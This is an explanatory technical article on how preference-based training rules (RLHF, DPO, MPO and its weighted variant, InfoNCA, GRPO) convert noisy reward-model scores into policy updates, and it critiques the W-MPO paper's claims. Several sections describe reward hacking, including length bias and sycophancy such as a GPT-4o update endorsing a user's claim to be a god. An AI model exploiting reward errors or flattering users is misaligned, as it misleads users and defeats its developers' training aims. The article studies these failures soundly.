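# Handling noisy reward-model scores in preference-based policy optimisation

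## How reward-model scores steer training, and how they go wrong

Preference-based policy optimisation is a family of methods that train a language model on judgements about which of its responses are better. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. People, or other AI models, compare responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons so that it can give any new response a single number, its *score*, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Mathematically, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

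Reward-model scores contain errors because the models learn from a limited number of comparisons, made by people who often disagree, and are then used in training to score responses unlike any in those comparisons. *Reward hacking* occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting these errors while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. More comparisons and better reward models help, but a developer can also change the rule that converts scores into policy updates. Each rule is vulnerable to different errors, so a wrong score that has little effect under one can dominate training under another.

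### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is that item's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score $r$, the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given the prompt $x$, becomes

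$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 1 means that annotators choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 4 about 98%.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They then adjust its parameters $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

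$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ for the preferred response of each pair and $y_l$ for the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 therefore does not mean "good", and a 3 on one prompt need not match a 3 on another. Scores are not probabilities either, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that anyone who needs a calibrated confidence has to add a separate step to convert them. Developers set the zero point by convention. OpenAI shifted the scores for InstructGPT, an early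 instruction-following model, so that responses written by the human labellers averaged zero, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

The size of a score gap does carry information, but less when the gap is large. If the gap between two responses is 4, annotators will pick the worse one in about 18 of 1,000 comparisons. If the gap is 8, they will do so about once in 3,000. It therefore takes a few hundred comparisons between similar responses to tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 8, but only a handful to tell which response is better. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GOPO* that the order of the scores is often more reliable than the distances between them. When the gap is very small, the order is weak evidence too. A gap of 0.04 corresponds to a 51% preference, and only the size of the gap shows that the order means little.

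The comparisons also add noise. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on a group of labellers predicted that group's choices with 72.4% accuracy and other labellers' choices with 69.6%. Each recorded choice also doesn't show how close the call was. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that preferences of 51% and 99% can produce the same label, and that a single score from a Bradley–Terry model comes with no measure of its uncertainty.

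### From scores to a changed policy

At each training step, the current policy writes a *group* of several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores each response. A rule converts the scores into one signed number per response, the *advantage*. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The updated policy then writes the responses for the next step. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, each update used 1,024 scores, from eight responses to each of 128 prompts.

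The mathematics behind the update is short. Let $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\phi$ gives to response $y$. The aim is a high expected score, $J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is an average over responses that the policy itself writes:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

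We may subtract from the score any baseline $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. Its contribution is $b(x)\sum_y \nabla \pi_\phi(y \mid x)$, and because the probabilities always sum to 1, that sum of gradients is zero. The baseline leaves the average update as it was and makes single updates less erratic. This yields the general *policy gradient*, the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability:

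$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\,\big], \qquad A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x).$$

An obvious baseline is the group's mean score, and a response's *deviation* is its score minus that mean. Strictly, a response's baseline should exclude its own score, but Lambert shows that excluding it only multiplies every deviation by $K/(K-1)$ in a group of $K$ responses. Group means suit Bradley–Terry scores well because subtracting the mean removes the constant that the reward model's loss leaves undetermined. Many training rules modify this deviation. GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), for instance, divides it by the *spread*, the standard deviation of the group's scores.

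The sign and the size of an advantage do different work. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider one response's term by itself. After a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of the response has changed by approximately

$$\eta\, A(x,y)\, \big\lVert \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The other two factors cannot be negative, so the sign of the advantage determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. An error that reverses the sign is called a *sign flip*, and it makes training promote a response it should suppress, or the reverse. Ono and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that sign flips cause much of reward hacking. Errors in size also matter, because a response with the right sign but a greatly inflated advantage can outweigh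 the rest of the batch.

Common implementations also limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and its relatives, a response stops contributing to the update once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio in the direction its advantage indicates. When an inaccurate score moves the policy in the wrong direction, this limit slows the change but does not reverse it.

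### The KL penalty

Reward models are most accurate on responses like those in their training comparisons. Developers therefore often charge the policy for moving away from a fixed *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it stood before this stage of training. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

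The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026, although many developers omit it when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

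The penalty restrains errors and real quality alike. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An error of $e$ in one score multiplies that response's probability, relative to the others, by $\exp(e/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, an error of 0.01 changes it by 1%, and an error of 10 changes it by a factor of about 22,000. A larger $\beta$ shrinks both effects, and shrinks the effect of true differences in the same way.

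In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies with penalties of different strengths for moving away from the initial policy. They found that true quality, as they measured it, depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

How well the penalty protects also depends on the rarest and largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as true utility plus error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score with almost no divergence from the reference model and no gain in utility. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces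 a response with an enormous error. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises utility without bound. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked mostly light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

### Training on pairs without a separate reward model

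Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same penalised objective without sampling groups or fitting a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the formula for the best policy and solve it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible responses. It depends on the prompt alone, however, and so it cancels from any difference between two responses. What remains, taken for the policy in training, is the *implicit score* $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It records how much more probable the response has become than it was under the reference model. Putting implicit scores in place of a reward model's scores in the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

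$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected response $y_l$, weighted by $\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)$. The weight is largest for pairs where the rejected response has the higher implicit score $\hat r$.

Reward-model errors can still enter DPO training, because developers may use a reward model to choose the preferred response in each pair. If the model scores the worse response higher, the pair is swapped, and DPO's weighting can make the damage worse. When the policy already favours the better response, DPO treats the swapped pair as a mistake by the policy and gives it a weight above one half. Plain DPO also ignores the size of the score gap, so it treats a pair whose scores differ by 0.01 the same as a pair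 whose scores differ by 4.

### Four kinds of scoring error

*Small random errors* affect every score by a modest amount, in directions that have nothing to do with one another. "Random" here does not mean that the number changes on a second reading. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score each time, so scoring it again gains nothing. Across many prompts, however, these errors push the policy in unrelated directions and largely cancel. They mostly waste effort. If quality and error are independent and follow normal curves, the expected true gain is the gain in score times

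$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})},$$

a formula that Gao and colleagues derive. With equal variances, half of any improvement in score is real. Under errors of this sort alone, true quality keeps rising with the score, if more slowly, so they cannot explain why it eventually falls.

The same modest errors make the ranking nearly random in a *near-tie*, a group whose scores differ by no more than the reward model's error. Whether this does harm depends on the training rule. A rule whose updates are proportional to the score gaps will barely change the policy, but one that enlarges small gaps will train it on noise.

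A *large isolated error* is a badly wrong score for one response in a group whose other responses are scored correctly. It can occur, for example, when the response contains an oddity that never appeared in the reward model's training comparisons. A single inflated score raises the group's mean, which serves as the baseline, so every other response looks worse by comparison. The error can't be detected from the scores alone, since a truly outstanding response would produce the same numbers.

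A *shared bias* consistently favours some feature of responses. Hahami and colleagues name two well-documented cases, length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert traces such behaviour partly to preference data that rewards supportive answers over accurate ones. A bias that raises all scores in a group equally has no effect, because the baseline removes it. The bias distorts training when it differs within the group, so that longer or more flattering responses score higher on prompt after prompt. More samples reduce the random noise in the update but leave this error in place. Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) helps only to the extent that their biases differ.

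Shared biases also get worse as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which longer answers really were better. The policy learns to write longer answers, goes beyond the range of lengths in those comparisons, and keeps scoring higher after the extra words have stopped helping. They attribute most of the eventual fall in true quality to this type of failure.

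### Testing with a proxy and a gold model

Measuring reward hacking directly would require human judgements at every stage of training, at great expense. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model. This *gold* model, with 6 billion parameters, defined true quality by fiat. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

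$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with a smaller $b$, and hence a later and gentler decline, for larger proxies.

Many later studies, including one by Ono and colleagues, use this design, and two of its features affect how to read their results. First, in the original version the preferred response was always the one with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no random mistakes, and the proxy's errors came from its limited size and data. A method that succeeds there has not been tested on labels from annotators who are careless or disagree with each other. Second, the gold model may give long or flattering answers higher scores, and the test then counts those answers as good. The test can't detect a bias that the proxy and gold model share, so it probably overstates how well methods work if they leave that bias uncorrected. Gao and colleagues acknowledge both that reward models are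 correlated and that labels differ from what people actually want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later repeated the exercise in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons. In some runs they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. With or without this noise, the best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well, but the exact curve matters less than its slow growth. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of the logarithm grows by a factor of only 1.4. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, but they suggest that adding preference data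 reduces scoring errors slowly, which gives developers a reason to handle the errors during training as well.

### Three groups of scores

Three invented groups of five responses make it possible to compare training rules by hand.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in group A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Score in group B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Score in group C | 2 | 1 | 10 | −1 | −2 |

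In group A the scores are correct, so a sound rule should make the first two responses more likely, make the last two less likely and leave the probability of the third about the same.

In group B, all five responses are equally good, and their scores differ only because of error. Each score is one hundredth of the corresponding score in group A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even the widest gap, between the first and last responses, amounts to a preference of 51 to 49. Ideally, training on this group would leave the policy unchanged.

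Group C contains the same five responses as group A, but the reward model has made one large, isolated error by giving the middling third response a 10. Under the same formula, annotators would prefer this response to the truly best one almost 3,000 times as often as the reverse. The error also raises the group's mean from 0 to 2, which equals the best response's score. The ideal update is still the one for group A, but no rule can identify it from the five scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the third response really were that good.

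## Giving more weight to responses far from the mean score

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, propose a training rule that gives the most influence to the responses that score farthest from their group's mean. The basic method, multi-preference optimisation (MPO), extends DPO from a pair of responses to two sets, one preferred and one rejected. The weighted version, W-MPO, adds a term that grows with a response's distance from the mean. An earlier version of the paper, *SWEPO*, calls the distant responses "the most informative outliers" and likens the weighting to a curriculum.

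Giving more weight to responses far from the mean score has two possible advantages. First, the policy can learn what to imitate from exceptionally good responses and what to avoid from exceptionally bad ones, but it learns little of either from mediocre ones. Second, noise is less likely to put a distant response on the wrong side of the mean. Suppose that every score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and ignore the smaller error in the mean itself. A response whose true quality is 0.1 above the mean will then score below it 46% of the time, compared with only 2% for a response 2 points above the mean. If errors are equally large across the range of scores, a rule that favours distant responses will seldom push one in the wrong direction, and mistakes near the mean will do little damage because those responses get little weight. The argument depends on that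 condition, because an extreme score may also come from an extreme error.

### From a pair to two sets

A group of $K$ responses has scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, mean $\bar r$ and deviations $d_i = r_i - \bar r$. W-MPO first splits the group into a preferred set $Y^+$ of responses that score above the mean and a rejected set $Y^-$ of those at or below it. If all the scores are equal, the preferred set is empty and training skips the prompt.

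The next step is to define the probability that one set beats another. MPO extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to groups. We draw one response from the whole group with a probability proportional to its strength, and the preferred set "wins" if the draw comes from it. As in DPO, the strength is the exponential of the implicit score $\hat r_i$, so

$$P_{\text{MPO}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in Y^+} e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\hat r_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log P_{\text{MPO}}.$$

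With one response in each set, this is the DPO loss.

W-MPO adds the absolute deviation to the exponent, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$:

$$P = \frac{\sum_{i \in Y^+} e^{\hat r_i + \alpha |d_i|}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\hat r_j + \alpha |d_j|}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{W-MPO}} = -\log P.$$

This amounts to multiplying each response's strength by a weight $w_i = e^{\alpha |d_i|}$. The weight is 1 at the mean. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 2.7 for a response 2 points away and 55 for a response 8 points away.

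Weighting responses by their distance from the mean score has no effect unless a group has at least three responses. In a group of two, both responses are equally far from the mean, so their weights are equal and cancel, which leaves plain DPO.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that the expected bias of the trained model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number $n$ of preferred responses per prompt grows. Bias here means the gap between the model's average on some attribute, such as length, and the average over all acceptable responses. The proof assumes that every preferred response is an independent draw from the acceptable ones, so it covers random variation in sampling but not scoring errors that put bad responses in the preferred set.

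### How hard the loss pushes each response

Let $p_i$ be a response's share of the weighted sum,

$$p_i = \frac{w_i e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j w_j e^{\hat r_j}},$$

so that $P$ is the sum of $p_i$ over the preferred set. We can write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{i \in Y^+} w_i e^{\hat r_i} + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j e^{\hat r_j}.$$

Differentiating the first term with respect to $\hat r_i$ gives $-p_i/P$ for a preferred response and 0 for a rejected one. The second term gives $p_i$ for both. Since $\hat r_i$ rises by $\beta$ for each unit of log-probability, and training moves against the gradient, the push on the log-probability of response $i$ is

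$$g_i = \begin{cases} +\beta\, p_i\, \dfrac{1-P}{P} & \text{if preferred,} \\[2mm] -\beta\, p_i & \text{if rejected.} \end{cases}$$

These pushes act as advantages, because the update is the sum of $g_i \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_i \mid x)$ over the group. The preferred shares add up to $P$ and the rejected shares to $1-P$, so the total push in each direction is $\beta(1-P)$. This total never exceeds $\beta$, however extreme the scores are, whereas an update proportional to the raw deviations is unbounded.

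More weight on a rejected response always pushes it down harder. A preferred response with more weight gets a larger share of the upward push, but the weight also raises $P$, which shrinks the total upward push. A group with a high $P$ counts as nearly learned under this loss, and a large enough weight can make $P$ high before the policy has learned anything.

### The rule applied to the three groups

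At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit scores are zero and the pushes depend only on the weights. The table shows the pushes for the three example groups in units of $\beta$, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (correct scores) | +0.34 | +0.21 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| Group B (near-tie) | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
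| Group C (third response wrongly scored 10) | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.21 | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.21 |

In group A the rule does roughly what it should. The best response gains the most probability and the worst loses the most, but the middle response also loses some when it should stay about the same.

Group B should receive no push, yet its total is slightly larger than group A's. All its weights are close to 1, so $P$ is roughly the preferred set's share of the responses, two out of five. Tiny differences in score determine which responses are in that set, and the push is full-sized whichever they are. Training skips the group only if the scores are exactly tied.

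The push also fades slowly. The implicit scores of the two sets must move apart by 2.6 to bring the total in group B down from $0.60\beta$ to $0.10\beta$. Gupta and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 in most of their runs, so the log-probabilities there would have to move apart by 260.

In group C the truly best response scores no higher than the inflated mean, so it falls in the rejected set and loses a little probability instead of gaining the most. Only the wrongly scored response is preferred, and its weight is so large that $P$ starts at 0.79 and the total push is well under half of group A's.

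This does protect the policy from the scoring error, though by accident. Unweighted MPO would push the wrongly scored response up by $0.80\beta$, almost four times as hard as W-MPO does. In W-MPO the push even weakens as the error grows, and a score of 20 instead of 10 would reduce it to about $0.01\beta$. The drawback is that the policy learns almost nothing from the group about the other four responses. A truly outstanding response would also get the same weak push, which fits poorly with the idea that the policy should learn the most from outliers.

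The weighting also protects only against wrongly high scores, and it makes the effect of a wrongly low score worse. Suppose the reward model had given the third response −10. The mean would fall to −2, the third response would dominate the rejected set, and the total push would be $0.80\beta$, nearly all of it against that response, which should not be pushed down at all. Under unweighted MPO, the total push would be $0.40\beta$, half of it against that response.

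### Absolute or signed deviation

Gupta and colleagues give two versions of the rule without noting the difference. The main text, the gradient analysis and the printed code add the absolute deviation $\alpha|d_i|$. The appendix detailing W-MPO, including its step-by-step algorithm, adds the signed deviation $\alpha d_i$. According to that appendix, the signed form makes the policy disprefer a response more strongly the further it falls below the mean.

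The gradient shows that a signed term instead weakens the push on rejected responses far below the mean. Such a response has a small weight and hence a small share $p_i$, and the push on a rejected response is proportional to its share. In group A the weights become 2.72, 1.65, 1, 0.61 and 0.37. The rule pushes the middle response down by $0.16\beta$, the second-worst by $0.10\beta$ and the worst by only $0.06\beta$. The total push drops from $0.55\beta$ to $0.31\beta$.

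In a group of two, the signed terms add $\alpha$ times the score gap to the preferred response's lead, as if the policy had already learned part of the preference. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a pair whose scores differ by 4 has an initial gradient weight of $0.12\beta$, compared with $0.50\beta$ for a pair with almost equal scores. The pairs with the clearest difference therefore get the least weight, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

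### Errors near the middle

Gupta and colleagues contrast W-MPO with GRPO, which uses signed advantages directly, and describe W-MPO as "robust to noise close to median responses". The formula supports this claim only in comparison with unweighted MPO. In group A, the weighting halves the push on the middle response, from $0.20\beta$ to $0.10\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ would reduce it further if the other responses are far from the mean.

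The claim fails when W-MPO is compared with GRPO. In GRPO, a response at the mean has an advantage of zero, so it receives no push. In W-MPO, the same response has a weight of 1 and still receives a push. In group A, that push is more than a third as large as the push on the worst response.

The push in W-MPO also jumps at the mean. If the middle response's score in group A rises from 0 to 0.01, the response crosses into the preferred set and its push changes from $-0.10\beta$ to $+0.08\beta$, because the sign depends on the set and the weight never falls below 1. With signed advantages, the same error would produce a push close to zero. Errors in scores near the mean are therefore the most likely to flip a sign in W-MPO, and the weighting only limits the effect of each flip.

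### Matching a softmax of the scores

InfoNCA, an older method for groups of scored responses, avoids both the split and the jump. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, convert the scores into a set of target probabilities with a softmax, and train the policy's implicit scores to reproduce them:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \log m_i.$$

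The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the target favours the top score. The derivation assumes that one of the $K$ responses comes from the ideal policy and the others from the reference model, and uses the scores to infer which one it is. With two responses, as the temperature approaches zero, the target puts all its probability on the higher-scoring response and the loss becomes the DPO loss.

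The push on response $i$ is $\beta(q_i - m_i)$. It reaches zero when the policy matches the target, so even a poor response can keep some probability. But MPO's loss keeps falling until the rejected responses have no probability left. Gupta and colleagues see this as an advantage, and it is one when the rejected responses are truly bad. If a scoring error put a response in the rejected set, a loss with a finite target does less harm.

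The total push on each group at the start of training, again in units of $\beta$, shows how differently the rules respond to the same errors, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for W-MPO and $\tau = 1$ for InfoNCA.

| Rule | Group A (correct) | Group B (near-tie) | Group C (isolated error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, no weights | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| W-MPO, absolute deviation | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| W-MPO, signed deviation | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
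| InfoNCA | 0.47 | 0.006 | 0.80 |

InfoNCA barely changes the near-tie, because nearly equal scores give nearly equal targets. In group C, it puts 99.95% of the target on the wrongly scored response. Gupta and colleagues criticise InfoNCA for relying on the size of the scores. That reliance harms the policy in group C but protects it in group B.

Chen and colleagues also point out a weakness of losses that only compare responses with one another. If the log-probabilities of all the responses fall by the same amount, the loss doesn't change, and in practice the preferred response often becomes less likely during training. W-MPO is also unaffected by such a shift, because it cancels from $P$. Chen and colleagues' remedy, NCA, trains the absolute level of each implicit score instead. On a dataset of mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral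 model rose from 24.5 to 35.7 with NCA and to 25.5 with DPO.

### What the experiments measured

The main benchmark for W-MPO is AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the policy wins, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers.

Gupta and colleagues trained policies in two main settings. In the first, the responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts. Each prompt has four responses written by various language models and rated by GPT-4 from 0 to 10. In the second setting, the policy wrote five new responses to each prompt, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored them. The table gives the length-controlled win rates.

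| Responses | Policy | Before training | GRPO | InfoNCA | DPO | MPO | W-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | 8.4 | 10.1 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 20.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | 6.2 | 8.2 | 15.9 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 20.1 |
| Policy's own | Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | – | – | 26.8 | 28.2 | 29.5 |
| Policy's own | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | – | – | 40.3 | 49.0 | 52.1 |

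W-MPO beats MPO in all four rows, by 1.3 to 3.1 points. In the two rows with the policy's own responses, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If we treat the errors as independent, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither gain is clearly distinguishable from chance. A small benefit is still plausible because W-MPO does better in every row.

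The evidence for using more than two responses is somewhat better. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, MPO's win rates rose steadily as the number of responses per prompt went from two to eight. Chen and colleagues found a similar improvement with InfoNCA and NCA, whose average results rose from 81.9 with two responses to 83.5 with four. However, the two groups' results for InfoNCA conflict, since it beat DPO in Chen and colleagues' tests but lost to it in the table above. The DPO figures in the table's lower two rows come from another paper, so the large gap between DPO and MPO for Llama may partly reflect differences in data and settings.

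It is hard to establish how strongly the W-MPO runs weighted the responses, because the formula in the main text and the printed code differ. Gupta and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of 10. With that value, the formula would give a response 22,000 times the weight of one a single point closer to the mean. The code instead divides the scores by $\alpha$ and later multiplies the deviation by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, a response one point farther from the mean gets only 0.1% more weight, so W-MPO is practically the same as MPO.

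In an experiment that varied $\alpha$ for Mistral on UltraFeedback, the win rate was 20.3 at the best setting, 0.1, and fell to 14.4 at 0.01. The accompanying text attributes the fall to compressed score differences, but under the printed code, a value of 0.01 enlarges the differences a hundredfold. If that code produced the results, mild weighting helped slightly and strong weighting did worse than none.

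None of these experiments tests robustness to noise directly, because none adds known errors to the scores and compares how well the methods perform. The other tests instead vary the amount of data, the training time, $\beta$ and the sampling temperature. The runs on the policy's own responses cannot test the claim about middle-scoring responses either, because they use only the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring of the five responses in the loss.

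Gupta and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They write that miscalibrated or systematically biased scores could distort the split into preferred and rejected sets, and they suggest that future work build the reward model's uncertainty into the method. They also list as limitations the growing amount of compute needed to train on very large groups and the crudeness of sorting responses into just two sets.

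### A weak test of GRPO

The low GRPO scores in the table don't confirm the statement by Gupta and colleagues that methods like GRPO "only work with verifiable rewards", meaning rewards from an automatic check of the answer. The researchers ran GRPO on the fixed UltraFeedback responses. Other models had written all of these responses, but the policy gradient requires responses from the current policy.

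Training on fresh responses also means that when an update goes too far, the next batch of responses scores worse and the following update can correct it. GRPO can't make this correction when it trains on fixed data. DPO and MPO were designed for fixed data, and their updates shrink as $P$ approaches 1.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared GRPO with DPO under conditions that suit GRPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on scores from a learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B. GRPO, using new responses from the policy at every step, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.3 to 75.2. DPO reached 53.2 on responses collected before training and 83.1 on new responses at every step. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the spread, so the results reveal little about the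 effect of that division, but they show that signed advantages can work with imperfect scores.

Switching to fresh responses improved DPO by 30 points, far more than the gap between any two losses in the W-MPO experiments on UltraFeedback. A ranking of methods on fixed data may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking in online training. Part of the improvement may also come from reward hacking, since Lanchantin and colleagues report that responses grew longer as the policies exploited the reward model's bias towards longer responses. They tried to limit this by using length-adjusted scores to select checkpoints.

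*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses GRPO, as the baseline in online training on UltraFeedback prompts with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to the reward-model family that scored the W-MPO responses. The paper's new method reached higher rewards than GRPO, but both trained on learned scores. A fair test of W-MPO against GRPO would give both methods fresh responses, the same reward model and known errors in the scores.

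### Later versions of the idea

The same researchers have since become more cautious about weighting by distance. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) drop the reference model and offer both a weighted and an unweighted loss. They recommend the weighted loss for fixed datasets with reliable, fine-grained scores. For responses generated by the policy itself, they prefer the unweighted loss because they consider reward-model noise a greater concern there.

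On UltraFeedback, the weighted loss won by 24.6 to 22.8 with Mistral and by 26.6 to 25.6 with Llama. The main results for the policy's own responses include no weighted version, so they don't show how much noise hurts the weighted loss. Still, the recommendation is hard to reconcile with the claim that weighting by distance makes training more robust. The weighted loss also uses the signed deviation, so it pushes the worst responses down least.

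The choice of which responses to train on matters as well, because a policy can produce far more than a training step can handle. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, sample 32 responses per prompt and keep the highest-scoring one together with a small number of rejected ones. They compare three ways to choose the rejected responses:

- *Bottom-k* takes the lowest scores.
- *Coreset* groups the responses by meaning, using numerical representations of the text, and takes the lowest-scoring response from each cluster.
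- *Opt-Select* looks for a set of rejected responses that lies close in meaning to as many low-scoring responses as possible. It rests on the assumption that when training suppresses one response, similar responses become less likely too.

The argument for coreset and Opt-Select conflicts with the original emphasis on outliers. The lowest-scoring responses may all fail in the same way, in which case training on them alone would not discourage mediocre responses with other faults. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rates were 50.8% for bottom-k, 52.4% for coreset and 51.6% for Opt-Select. Training on only the best and worst response with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model, gave 47.6%.

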